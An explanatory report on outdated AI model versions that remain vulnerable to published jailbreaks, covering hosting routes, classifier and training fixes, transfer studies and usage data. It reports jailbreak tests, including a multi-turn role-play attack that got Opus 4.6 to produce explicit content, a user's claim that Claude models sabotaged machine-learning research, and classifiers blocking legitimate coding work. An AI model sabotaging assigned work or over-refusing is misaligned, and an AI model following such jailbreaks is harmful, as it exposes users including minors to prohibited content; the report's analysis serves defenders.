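# Outdated AI models with known jailbreaks: why they stay in use and who must act

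## How AI models are released, hosted and jailbroken

Companies that build large AI models release new versions every few months and usually keep several older ones running. Users, researchers and criminals keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When somebody publishes a jailbreak, the newest version often resists it while an older one still on sale does not. For example, Bianews reported in *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted a jailbreak that worked on Opus 4.6, which customers could still use. Whose computers the old version runs on largely determines what anyone can do about it.

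### Versions and aliases

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed release with its own weights and identifier. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. Software that uses a model includes the version's identifier, such as claude-opus-4-6, in each request.

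Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights behind an existing identifier and to release any changed model under a new one. A request for claude-opus-4-6 will therefore reach the same weights until Anthropic retires the model. The naming has confused people because Anthropic's earlier identifiers carried a date (claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929), and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias that pointed to the most recent dated snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, the short name has identified a single fixed snapshot.

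Other aliases cover a much wider range of models. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT subscribers currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the model behind it changed four times between late June and late November 2026. Google swaps the model behind gemini-flash-latest at every new release, after giving two weeks' notice by email. A business that calls such an alias gets each new version's fixes and new faults without changing its own code.

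OpenAI nevertheless recommends its named GPT-6.2 models for production software, and Google says most production apps should use a specific stable model. Engineers call this pinning a version. It is sensible because it helps keep software working, but it also leaves a great deal of software on old models.

Customers pin a model version mainly to keep behaviour they have tested. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests against both the old and the new model, and to compare outputs, speed and cost, before switching. That takes staff time, and sometimes the old code doesn't work with the new version. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from 4.7 onwards return an error if the software sets a custom "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are. An application that does this on Opus 4.6 would fail on Opus 4.7 until somebody rewrote it. Anthropic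 also warns companies that run its coding tool through a partner's cloud to pin versions first, because an alias may switch to a new model that some users' accounts have not enabled.

Cost can be a reason to stay on an older model or to leave it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) and $10 per million output tokens, half what it had charged for GPT-5.6 Sol since August. Customers who stayed on the older model avoided the expense of switching but paid more for each request. Certification can also keep a business on an older model. If a regulator or auditor approved a product with one particular version inside it, the business may need a new approval to replace that version.

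Parts of a model service can still change while the model's identifier stays fixed. Anthropic reserves the right to change the systems around the weights, including the router that directs requests and the systems that screen them for misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images without changing the models' names, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A developer can therefore add protection to an old version without breaking its promise to leave the weights alone.

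### Four routes to a model

Requests typed into a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, go to servers the developer controls. The developer decides which model versions the app offers, screens each request and generates the answer. It can also see what users write, change any safeguard quickly and switch a model off. A request to the newest model may still go to an older one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic's screening blocks a request to Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 receives the request instead and the user gets a notice.

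The second route is the developer's API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. A business, such as a homework-help website, sits between the user and the developer. It sees each request first, can filter it, and chooses which version of the model to use. The developer still runs the model and can intervene. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks agent work (tasks the model carries out over many steps) and can stop a conversation for review.

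Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which nobody stores their prompts or the model's answers. Screening can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator who learns of a jailbreak a month later has no record to search. Anthropic's change to its retention rules for Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 affected only customers with this arrangement.

A developer can switch off a model on its own API. Requests to a version fail after its retirement date, but a developer can also withdraw a model within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

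On both of these routes the developer is also the host, meaning whoever serves a model to others or distributes its weights. On a partner cloud, the developer and the host are different companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in every region, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access to the account, its logs, or customers' prompts and answers. AWS's *Abuse detection* adds that AWS may run its own misuse screening on other developers' models and may give those developers anonymised statistics.

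How much traffic AWS stores and reviews depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but it keeps nothing for Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing only the traffic that automated screening has flagged. A jailbreak aimed at an older Claude model on Bedrock therefore leaves less evidence, though there is a fair argument for watching the most capable models most closely. These terms can also change quickly. When Fable 5 launched, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Anthropic receive and review their prompts. AWS has since replaced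 that practice with its own review.

On this route, the developer and the cloud provider share control over safeguards and shutdown, and the division varies by service. Anthropic cannot access the accounts on Bedrock, so any new screening it wants to add there presumably has to go through AWS. Anthropic sets the retirement dates on Microsoft Foundry and on the services it operates itself inside Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon sets them for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude models it manages. The same Claude version bought through Amazon could therefore retire on different dates, depending on whether the customer uses Bedrock or the service Anthropic operates. Anthropic does keep some control in an emergency. The June suspension also covered the partner clouds, and Anthropic afterwards had to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

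The last route is a downloaded copy. Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AWS notes that a standalone copy processes data locally, separately from DeepSeek's own data collection. Only the person running the copy sees the request. That person can add or remove filters, retrain the weights, or keep running the model for as long as the hardware lasts, and DeepSeek cannot prevent it. Even the owner of the hardware may have limited control. AWS gives organisations tools to restrict DeepSeek models on their accounts, but the tools do not cover copies that customers import themselves or run directly on rented servers. AWS could presumably still shut down the server, but that is a much less targeted measure.

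### Trained refusals and outside filters

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and that tendency is part of the weights, so it is copied along with them. Developers also use classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier works only where someone runs it, and a person with a downloaded copy of the model can leave it out.

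Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar contrast. When the company tested that model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic judged the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Testing the weights alone and testing the product could therefore produce very different results for the same version.

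Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and users can trick them. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Ordinary users run into refusals as a result, and developers keep adjusting how much the classifiers block after release. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic described rewriting the rules for its biology classifier over several weeks to let more legitimate work through.

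The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked but that was unlikely to hurt anyone, narrow harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. People disagree about how to classify particular cases, and even about whether they are jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

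### Known-vulnerable versions

A known-vulnerable version is one on which a documented jailbreak still works. Taken loosely, the term would cover nearly every model on the market. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", and outside testing supports this. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports results from 0DIN, which tests models against a collection of known jailbreaks. 0DIN found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The last figure is a minimum because the June suspension cut the testing short. Newer versions were clearly harder to break, but some jailbreaks still worked on each.

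Other tests had similar results. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded in the judgment of at least four of five AI judges. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested systems from several developers and found that, on average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks. Results varied widely between systems. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, so a jailbreak that works against one model may have no effect on another or even reduce its unsafe answers.

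The term is therefore meaningful only if it names both the jailbreak and the exact model version, because closely related models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 sets of training data. For each set, they trained three models that differed only in the random starting point and data order of the main training run. They then made two versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how closely the prompts that worked on one model matched those that worked on another.

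Results for two models from the same main training run correlated almost perfectly, at 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two separate runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on entirely different data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. These models had at most a billion weights, far fewer than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a version is vulnerable to a jailbreak, or safe from it, because a similar version was.

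A claim that a model is vulnerable to a jailbreak needs a date, because the classifiers around a version can change while its identifier stays the same. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model came back on 1 July under the same name with a new classifier, which by Anthropic's account blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. A mid-June statement that Fable 5 was vulnerable to the technique was accurate then but mostly wrong three weeks later. Naming the access route often helps too, since the same weights may have a new classifier on the developer's API and none elsewhere.

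## How a jailbreak is fixed, and which versions get the fix

Developers have two main ways to fix a jailbreak. They can train the model further until it declines the request, or they can change the classifiers around it to block the request or the answer. Further training changes the weights and produces a new version, so software that still calls the old version doesn't benefit. Developers can add a classifier without changing the weights, so a classifier fix is much easier to backport, which means applying a fix made for a newer version to an older one still in use.

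### Further training

The safety training that Chang and colleagues gave their 150 small models shows roughly how this works. Following a published recipe called Tülu 3, they first trained each model on example answers, including answers to harmful requests and to jailbreaks that people had used in practice. They then trained it on pairs of answers to teach it which was better. A developer repairing a particular jailbreak would add examples of that jailbreak paired with refusals, probably along with similar-looking harmless requests so that the model keeps answering those. Before releasing the retrained model under a new identifier, the developer has to test it on everything customers use it for, not only on the jailbreak.

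The outcome of this later training is hard to predict. Chang and colleagues also measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against each model. The order of the training examples, which they shuffled at random, accounted for about 19% of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 37%. A developer could therefore train the same model twice on the same examples and get two versions that differ in overall resistance to jailbreaks.

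Training against jailbreaks can also make a model worse at other things. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by successive models, cites research by Liu and colleagues in which safety training improved resistance to jailbreaks but made models less robust at classification tasks. It also cites evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's existing safety training, more in some categories than in others. An update meant only to improve a model's coding could therefore reopen a jailbreak that earlier training had closed.

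Customers may notice that a model has changed without being able to tell how. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, described a complaint from Pietro Schirano, who said that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research and who built a tool to send such work to other models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while a model is running, but that it had limited some AI research skills in Fable 5.2 during training. These limits were not a jailbreak fix, and they may not explain everything Schirano saw. But a jailbreak fix made in training would cause the same difficulty, because users see no notice when a model's weights have changed and cannot easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a restriction or a mistake.

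A developer could apply this kind of fix to an old model by giving it the same extra training, but the result would be another version. Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind an identifier, so a repaired Opus 4.6 would need a new one, and customers who had pinned the original would stay on it until they switched. If they have to switch anyway, many might as well move to a newer model. Retraining and testing each old version separately would also be a lot of work for products the developer intends to retire, so it has good reason to put that effort into its next release.

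A possible middle course is to leave the model's weights alone and train a short prefix, a small set of extra numbers that goes in front of every input. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because major updates are costly and infrequent, which leaves models in use with known safety gaps. For LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, the prefix added 0.003% to the number of weights. It steered the model towards the behaviour of a safer reference model, and the improvements in toxicity, bias and refusal of harmful requests were comparable to those of models with stronger safety training.

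A developer could send such a patch to every host of an old version without replacing the version. The patch would still change how the model answers, so customers who had pinned the version would have to test their software again. Whoever runs the model can also leave the prefix out. LLaMA-2 is much weaker than current commercial models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on them.

### Changing the classifier

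For example, when Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it first rewrote the classifier's rules, which it calls a "constitution", to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that it still caught both harmful requests and professional research that could serve a weapons programme as well as medicine. Customers did not have to change the version they called.

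That revision loosened the safeguards, but a developer can follow the same steps to close a gap. Updating the classifier takes less compute than retraining the main model, because the classifier is smaller, and it leaves the main model's skills unchanged. However, running the classifier adds compute to every request, and a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers most hinder people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Anthropic intends them to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), both of which security professionals do as part of their jobs. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. The safety margin also catches a large fraction of lower-risk security work.

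A classifier that reads only text can screen any hosted version, old or new. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend screening requests, reasoning and answers in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the testing organisation FAR.AI. They note that the screening can use either text or the model's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a request. Activations differ between versions, so a classifier that reads them would need new training for each old version, though this is less work than retraining the old version itself.

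Backporting a classifier can still disrupt the software that customers pinned a version to protect. An application that worked in May could start getting refusals in June, even though its code and model identifier had not changed. This would not break Anthropic's promise, which covers only the weights. But a developer might hesitate to impose a stricter filter on customers who stayed on an old version to avoid changes. It would have to judge whether the jailbreak is dangerous enough to justify the disruption.

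### The Fable 5 repair

In June 2026, Anthropic chose a new classifier to fix the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported in Fable 5. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Opus 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

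Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work within the safety margin, but it trained the new classifier anyway. Anthropic says the technique still gets past the classifier in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the model may then give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The personal blog Rentier Digital reported that BridgeBench's creators reran their coding tests on Fable 5 the day after it returned from its June suspension, and that its debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks in TypeScript went to Opus 4.8 instead, and the testers scored each of those as zero. The drop therefore mostly reflects how often the classifier blocked a task, and is weak evidence of how well Fable 5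 debugs code. Twelve tasks is also a small sample, but a customer paying for Fable 5 to debug TypeScript would have had good reason to be annoyed.

Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. At launch, before the June repair, it had said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and that interventions on medical and biology questions would fall by 85%. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

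### An old version inside a new product

Anthropic's apps pass blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 by default, according to a company explanation that Constellation Research quotes. Opus 4.8's answer appears in the same conversation, labelled with the model's name. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can also be set to refuse such requests instead.

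Anthropic reroutes flagged requests to the older model because it is less capable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. It can still give useful answers to harmless questions that the classifier flagged by mistake, but it is less able to help with dangerous ones.

Rerouting also makes Fable 5 depend on Opus 4.8. When a classifier blocks a request, users of the newest model rely on the skills and safeguards of an older one they may never have heard of. Anthropic cannot switch off Opus 4.8 without choosing another fallback or refusing those requests. By August, it was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead. Rerouting also complicates outside testing. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organisations could not fully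 evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

The older model's safeguards are also weakest on some of the topics Anthropic sends to it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran two kinds of attack against all three models it tested. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 9.24% of attempts on cybersecurity topics, compared with 5.76% across all topics. It sometimes helped with ransomware and exploit development, while attacks on those topics almost never worked against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

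This probably gives attackers very little, because they can buy access to Opus 4.8 directly. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, which they defined in their tests as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Still, a jailbreak that works on Opus 4.8 is relevant to the safety of Fable 5 as long as Opus 4.8 stands in for it.

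The arrangement also suggests that Anthropic did not backport the June classifier in the same form. If Opus 4.8 had the same filter, it would block the requests that Fable 5 passed to it, and sending them would be pointless. Anthropic might see no need to backport the filter because its general policy is to try to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and it regards finding the rest as mostly useful to defenders. On that reasoning, a weaker model can safely do things that the classifiers around a stronger one block. This is sensible for cyber work, where the main concern is how much the model adds to what attackers already have. It is less persuasive for content that does the same harm whichever model produces it, such as sexual material shown to a child.

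### Opus 4.6 and the TechCrunch tests

In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch tested how well older Claude models followed Anthropic's ban on explicit sexual content. Antipov (2026) reported in *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости* that Opus 4.6 complied with all ten of TechCrunch's direct requests, without a jailbreak. An independent researcher in Britain had also given TechCrunch a multi-turn jailbreak, which works over the course of a conversation, and TechCrunch reproduced it five times. In a separate scenario that TechCrunch created, Claude refused a request at first and then complied after further persuasion. An outside AI safety specialist reviewed the method and considered it sound.

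The multi-turn jailbreak worked on Opus 3, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7 or later models. Anthropic still sold all three affected models through its API, and Microsoft and Amazon offered Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on their clouds. The researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, and by email to its user safety team. He received only automatic replies, according to the emails TechCrunch saw.

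Anthropic replied, in effect, that the harm was low, saying that sexual and romantic role-play makes up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. It acknowledged that users can gradually steer a role-play towards prohibited content, and said that it strengthens its safeguards with every new model. According to Bianews, the company also argued that a weakness in adult content does not imply a similar weakness in areas such as cyberattacks, because those have separate protections. Anthropic had said in July that prohibited content ranges from harmless to harmful, and that it may rely mainly on closer monitoring for the milder cases.

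The point about separate protections is plausible, because a classifier for biology or cyber requests does not depend on whether the model's training holds up in a romantic role-play. The results from Timm and colleagues for Opus 4.8 are consistent with this, but that model is two releases newer than Opus 4.6, so we can infer only a little about Opus 4.6 from them. The 0.1% figure is weaker support because it measures how often people have such conversations, while the tests examined what happens when they do.

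The strongest objection to calling the harm low concerns children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's age is no excuse while so many services still offer it. That seems right about responsibility, since Anthropic could still decide what safeguards to put around Opus 4.6.

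Anthropic had at least two options short of withdrawing the model. If the newer versions resist the jailbreak because of their training, as the company's remark about each new model suggests, giving Opus 4.6 the same fix would have meant making another version. Anthropic could instead have put a classifier for sexual content in front of Opus 4.6 on its own API and asked the cloud companies to do the same. The classifier would probably have wrongly flagged some novelists, sex educators and others with legitimate reasons to write about sex. Dubach (2026) noted on 7 November, eleven weeks after the tests, that Opus 4.6 was still available to customers as a legacy model.

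### Whether jailbreaks carry over

Anthropic's reply relies on newer models being safer, and on average they seem to be. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer was concrete and complete and matched the harmful request. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones, but only because they could not follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave answers that were useless to the attacker. An old, weak model can therefore look safer in such a test than its refusals alone would justify.

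A jailbreak found on one version of a model may work much less often on other versions. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to build a set of attacks against each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, then replayed each set on the other three. The attacks produced harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model they were built for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the other generations, whether those were newer or older.

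This seems to conflict with the results of Chang and colleagues, who took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate training run on the same data. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as a success. Chang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal. When Mitra counted the same way, attacks from other generations succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 49% to 52% on Gemma 1. Attacks that get past refusals on one model seem to do so on another fairly often, but attacks that get harmful answers on one model do so on another much less often. The models in Mitra's study also differed more from each other, in size and design as well as in training.

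So a jailbreak published for one model may do little on an older or newer one. But people who run an old version are still at risk. Mitra's search found working attacks on every generation, and because an old version's weights never change, an attack that works on it will keep working until somebody changes the safeguards around the model.

Fixes can also be too narrow. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of them reworded from public sources. They expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, but they expected the same mechanisms to work in new words. In their tests of xAI's Grok, only biology improved. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

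### Whether fixes last

A newer version can also be less safe than the one it replaces. In Mitra's tests, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few to establish statistical significance, but every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests the redesign may have disrupted its safety training. Changes in the training data or the model's greater capability could also explain the result.

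The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence found something similar in Claude. Across the two kinds of attack it used on all three models, the success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Most of the rise came from attacks that reworded a request once to make it more persuasive, which succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The institute used a different AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so a stronger attacker may account for some of the rise. It used the same attacker against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so this caveat does not apply to the earlier fall.

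Researchers have seen the same unevenness in tests that involve no jailbreak. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested newer and older models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios to see whether they would break rules while working as agents. Five of the newer models broke rules less often than their predecessors, and four broke them more often. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

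A customer who moves off a known-vulnerable version therefore has to test the replacement for safety as well as performance, and skipping a version does not always help. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot improved faster at writing working code than at writing secure code, and that only their newest versions narrowed the gap. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed this, but a customer who upgraded in between would have ended up on one of the worse versions.

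## How much older and vulnerable versions are used

The harm a jailbreak of an old version can do depends partly on how many people still use that version. Published figures are easy to misread because they cover three different quantities. Availability is whether people can access a version. Use is how many requests or tokens people send to it, or how much money they spend on it. Misuse is how often people get it to do what its safeguards should prevent.

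Haiku 4.5 is one of the models on which TechCrunch reproduced a jailbreak. OpenRouter is a company that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. Its *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists four services that run the model: Anthropic's own and those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The list shows that the model is easy to get but doesn't measure how much people use it. OpenRouter also counts the requests for each model, which is a measure of use, but the count doesn't show how many requests were attempts to get prohibited content.

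### Old Claude versions on OpenRouter

Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests and 46 billion tokens in one day in August 2026, according to OpenRouter data that Bianews reported. Haiku 4.5, then ten months old, peaked that month at 5 million requests and about 39 billion tokens in a day. Bianews gives no figure for Opus 3, the oldest of the affected models.

OpenRouter's pages suggest that these are daily figures. The page *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) labels its numbers "Total usage per day", and one copy shows 22.1 billion input tokens. If the 46 billion covered all of August, the daily average would be about 1.5 billion, far below the Opus 4.6 figure. OpenRouter's page for Haiku 4.5 (2025) has the same label but shows only 3.76 billion input tokens, so the August peak may be well above that model's usual daily usage.

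The token counts also make the number of users look larger than it is. In August, requests averaged roughly 39,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,800 for Haiku 4.5, far more than a person usually types. Much of this probably comes from agents, which resend their instructions, files and earlier steps to the model with each new step. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) found that in September just under 90% of the tokens agents used were text the model had already processed. An agent can also make dozens of requests for one task, so even 1.17 million requests may come from a fairly small number of customers.

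Opus 4.6 made up less than half a percent of OpenRouter's traffic, based on the total on OpenRouter's home page. At some point after the release of Opus 5 in late July, that page listed more than 300 trillion tokens a month, or about 10 trillion a day. The comparison is rough because the platform is growing so fast. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

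OpenRouter carries only part of all traffic. Its data exclude requests that businesses send straight to Anthropic or through their own Amazon accounts, and anything people type into the Claude app. The August figures are therefore minimums for total use. Scaling them up would be unreliable because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. These customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may leave old versions sooner than a company with a single supplier. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of model downloads, considered using OpenRouter's data but judged its users and selection of models too limited.

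Less popular old versions are also hard to find in the data. OpenRouter offers more than 500 models, but its daily feed lists only the 50 most used. A version can drop off that list and still have thousands of users.

Many customers switch quickly to new models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data to track usage after three model releases. Use of each new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Customers of a newly released Claude Sonnet came mainly from older Sonnets.

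Other users stay with a model for a long time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed metadata covering more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and found that some of a model's earliest users kept using it far longer than later users did. The researchers think these early users had found a model that suited their task unusually well. Some software stays on an old version because nobody has planned a move. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had switched away from retired models, and four in five had done so only after the old model became unavailable. By late 2026 OpenRouter had devoted an issue of its data newsletter to why some people were still using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

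### What businesses pay for

Spending records cover some of the business customers that OpenRouter misses. Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, uses billing data from about 70,000 of them to estimate which AI models they buy. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 had the largest share at 28.0%, followed by Sonnet 4.6 (8.3%), Fable 5 (8.0%) and Opus 4.6 (6.9%). Haiku 4.5 had 1.0%.

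The ten versions on the list account for 63% of spending. The rest may be spending that Ramp could not match to a version, or spending on models ranked below these ten. If most of it is unmatched, Opus 4.6 accounted for about 11% of the spending that Ramp could match, a large share for a model that Anthropic had by then replaced three times.

Businesses also spent four times as much on Opus 4.6, which was vulnerable to the jailbreak that TechCrunch tested, as on Opus 4.7, the first Opus model to resist it. Some customers may have stayed on Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.7 changed the temperature settings, while those willing to rewrite their code could go straight to Opus 4.8.

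Spending understates the use of cheap models. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a fifth of the launch price of Opus 4.6. If customers used both models in similar ways, Haiku's 1.0% share of spending would buy about 70% as many tokens as Opus 4.6's 6.9% share. On OpenRouter in August, Haiku's token use was about 85% of Opus's. The two estimates are about as close as one could expect, given that the OpenRouter figure compares Haiku's peak with what may have been an ordinary day for Opus.

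Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model, accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought over about a month, and 11.4% of what they spent on them. OpenAI's equivalent, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI tokens. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp thinks the true figure for Fable 5 is lower.

Much of the 94% of Anthropic's business traffic that did not go to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, which was cheaper and was still the newest Opus model until 24 July. The 94% is therefore not the share that went to outdated models. Ramp's explanation is that most businesses do not think Fable 5, the most expensive model, is worth the price.

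An earlier survey by the venture-capital firm a16z, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, suggests that the pattern differs between developers. It found that 75% of Anthropic's business customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, far more than used its older and cheaper models, while OpenAI's customers still made significant use of earlier models. By July 2026, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 together accounted for only 2% of the Anthropic spending in Ramp's data. Usage and spending shares are not directly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that most of Anthropic's customers switch to newer models within months.

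Customers no longer have much reason to stay on Opus 4.6 for its price. It launched at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Dubach noted in November that Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most work at $4 and $20. Those who remain probably do so because switching takes work or because they like how Opus 4.6 behaves.

### Old open-weight models on hosted services

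Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the model, much as they would with Claude or GPT. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this market through AI Ping, a service that measures such hosts and routes requests to them. The data cover 29 hosts from October to December 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which the study counts together, received 32% of requests among the 16 groups of models it reports, although DeepSeek had already released V3.1 and V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also kept a visible share after the newer Qwen3 models came out.

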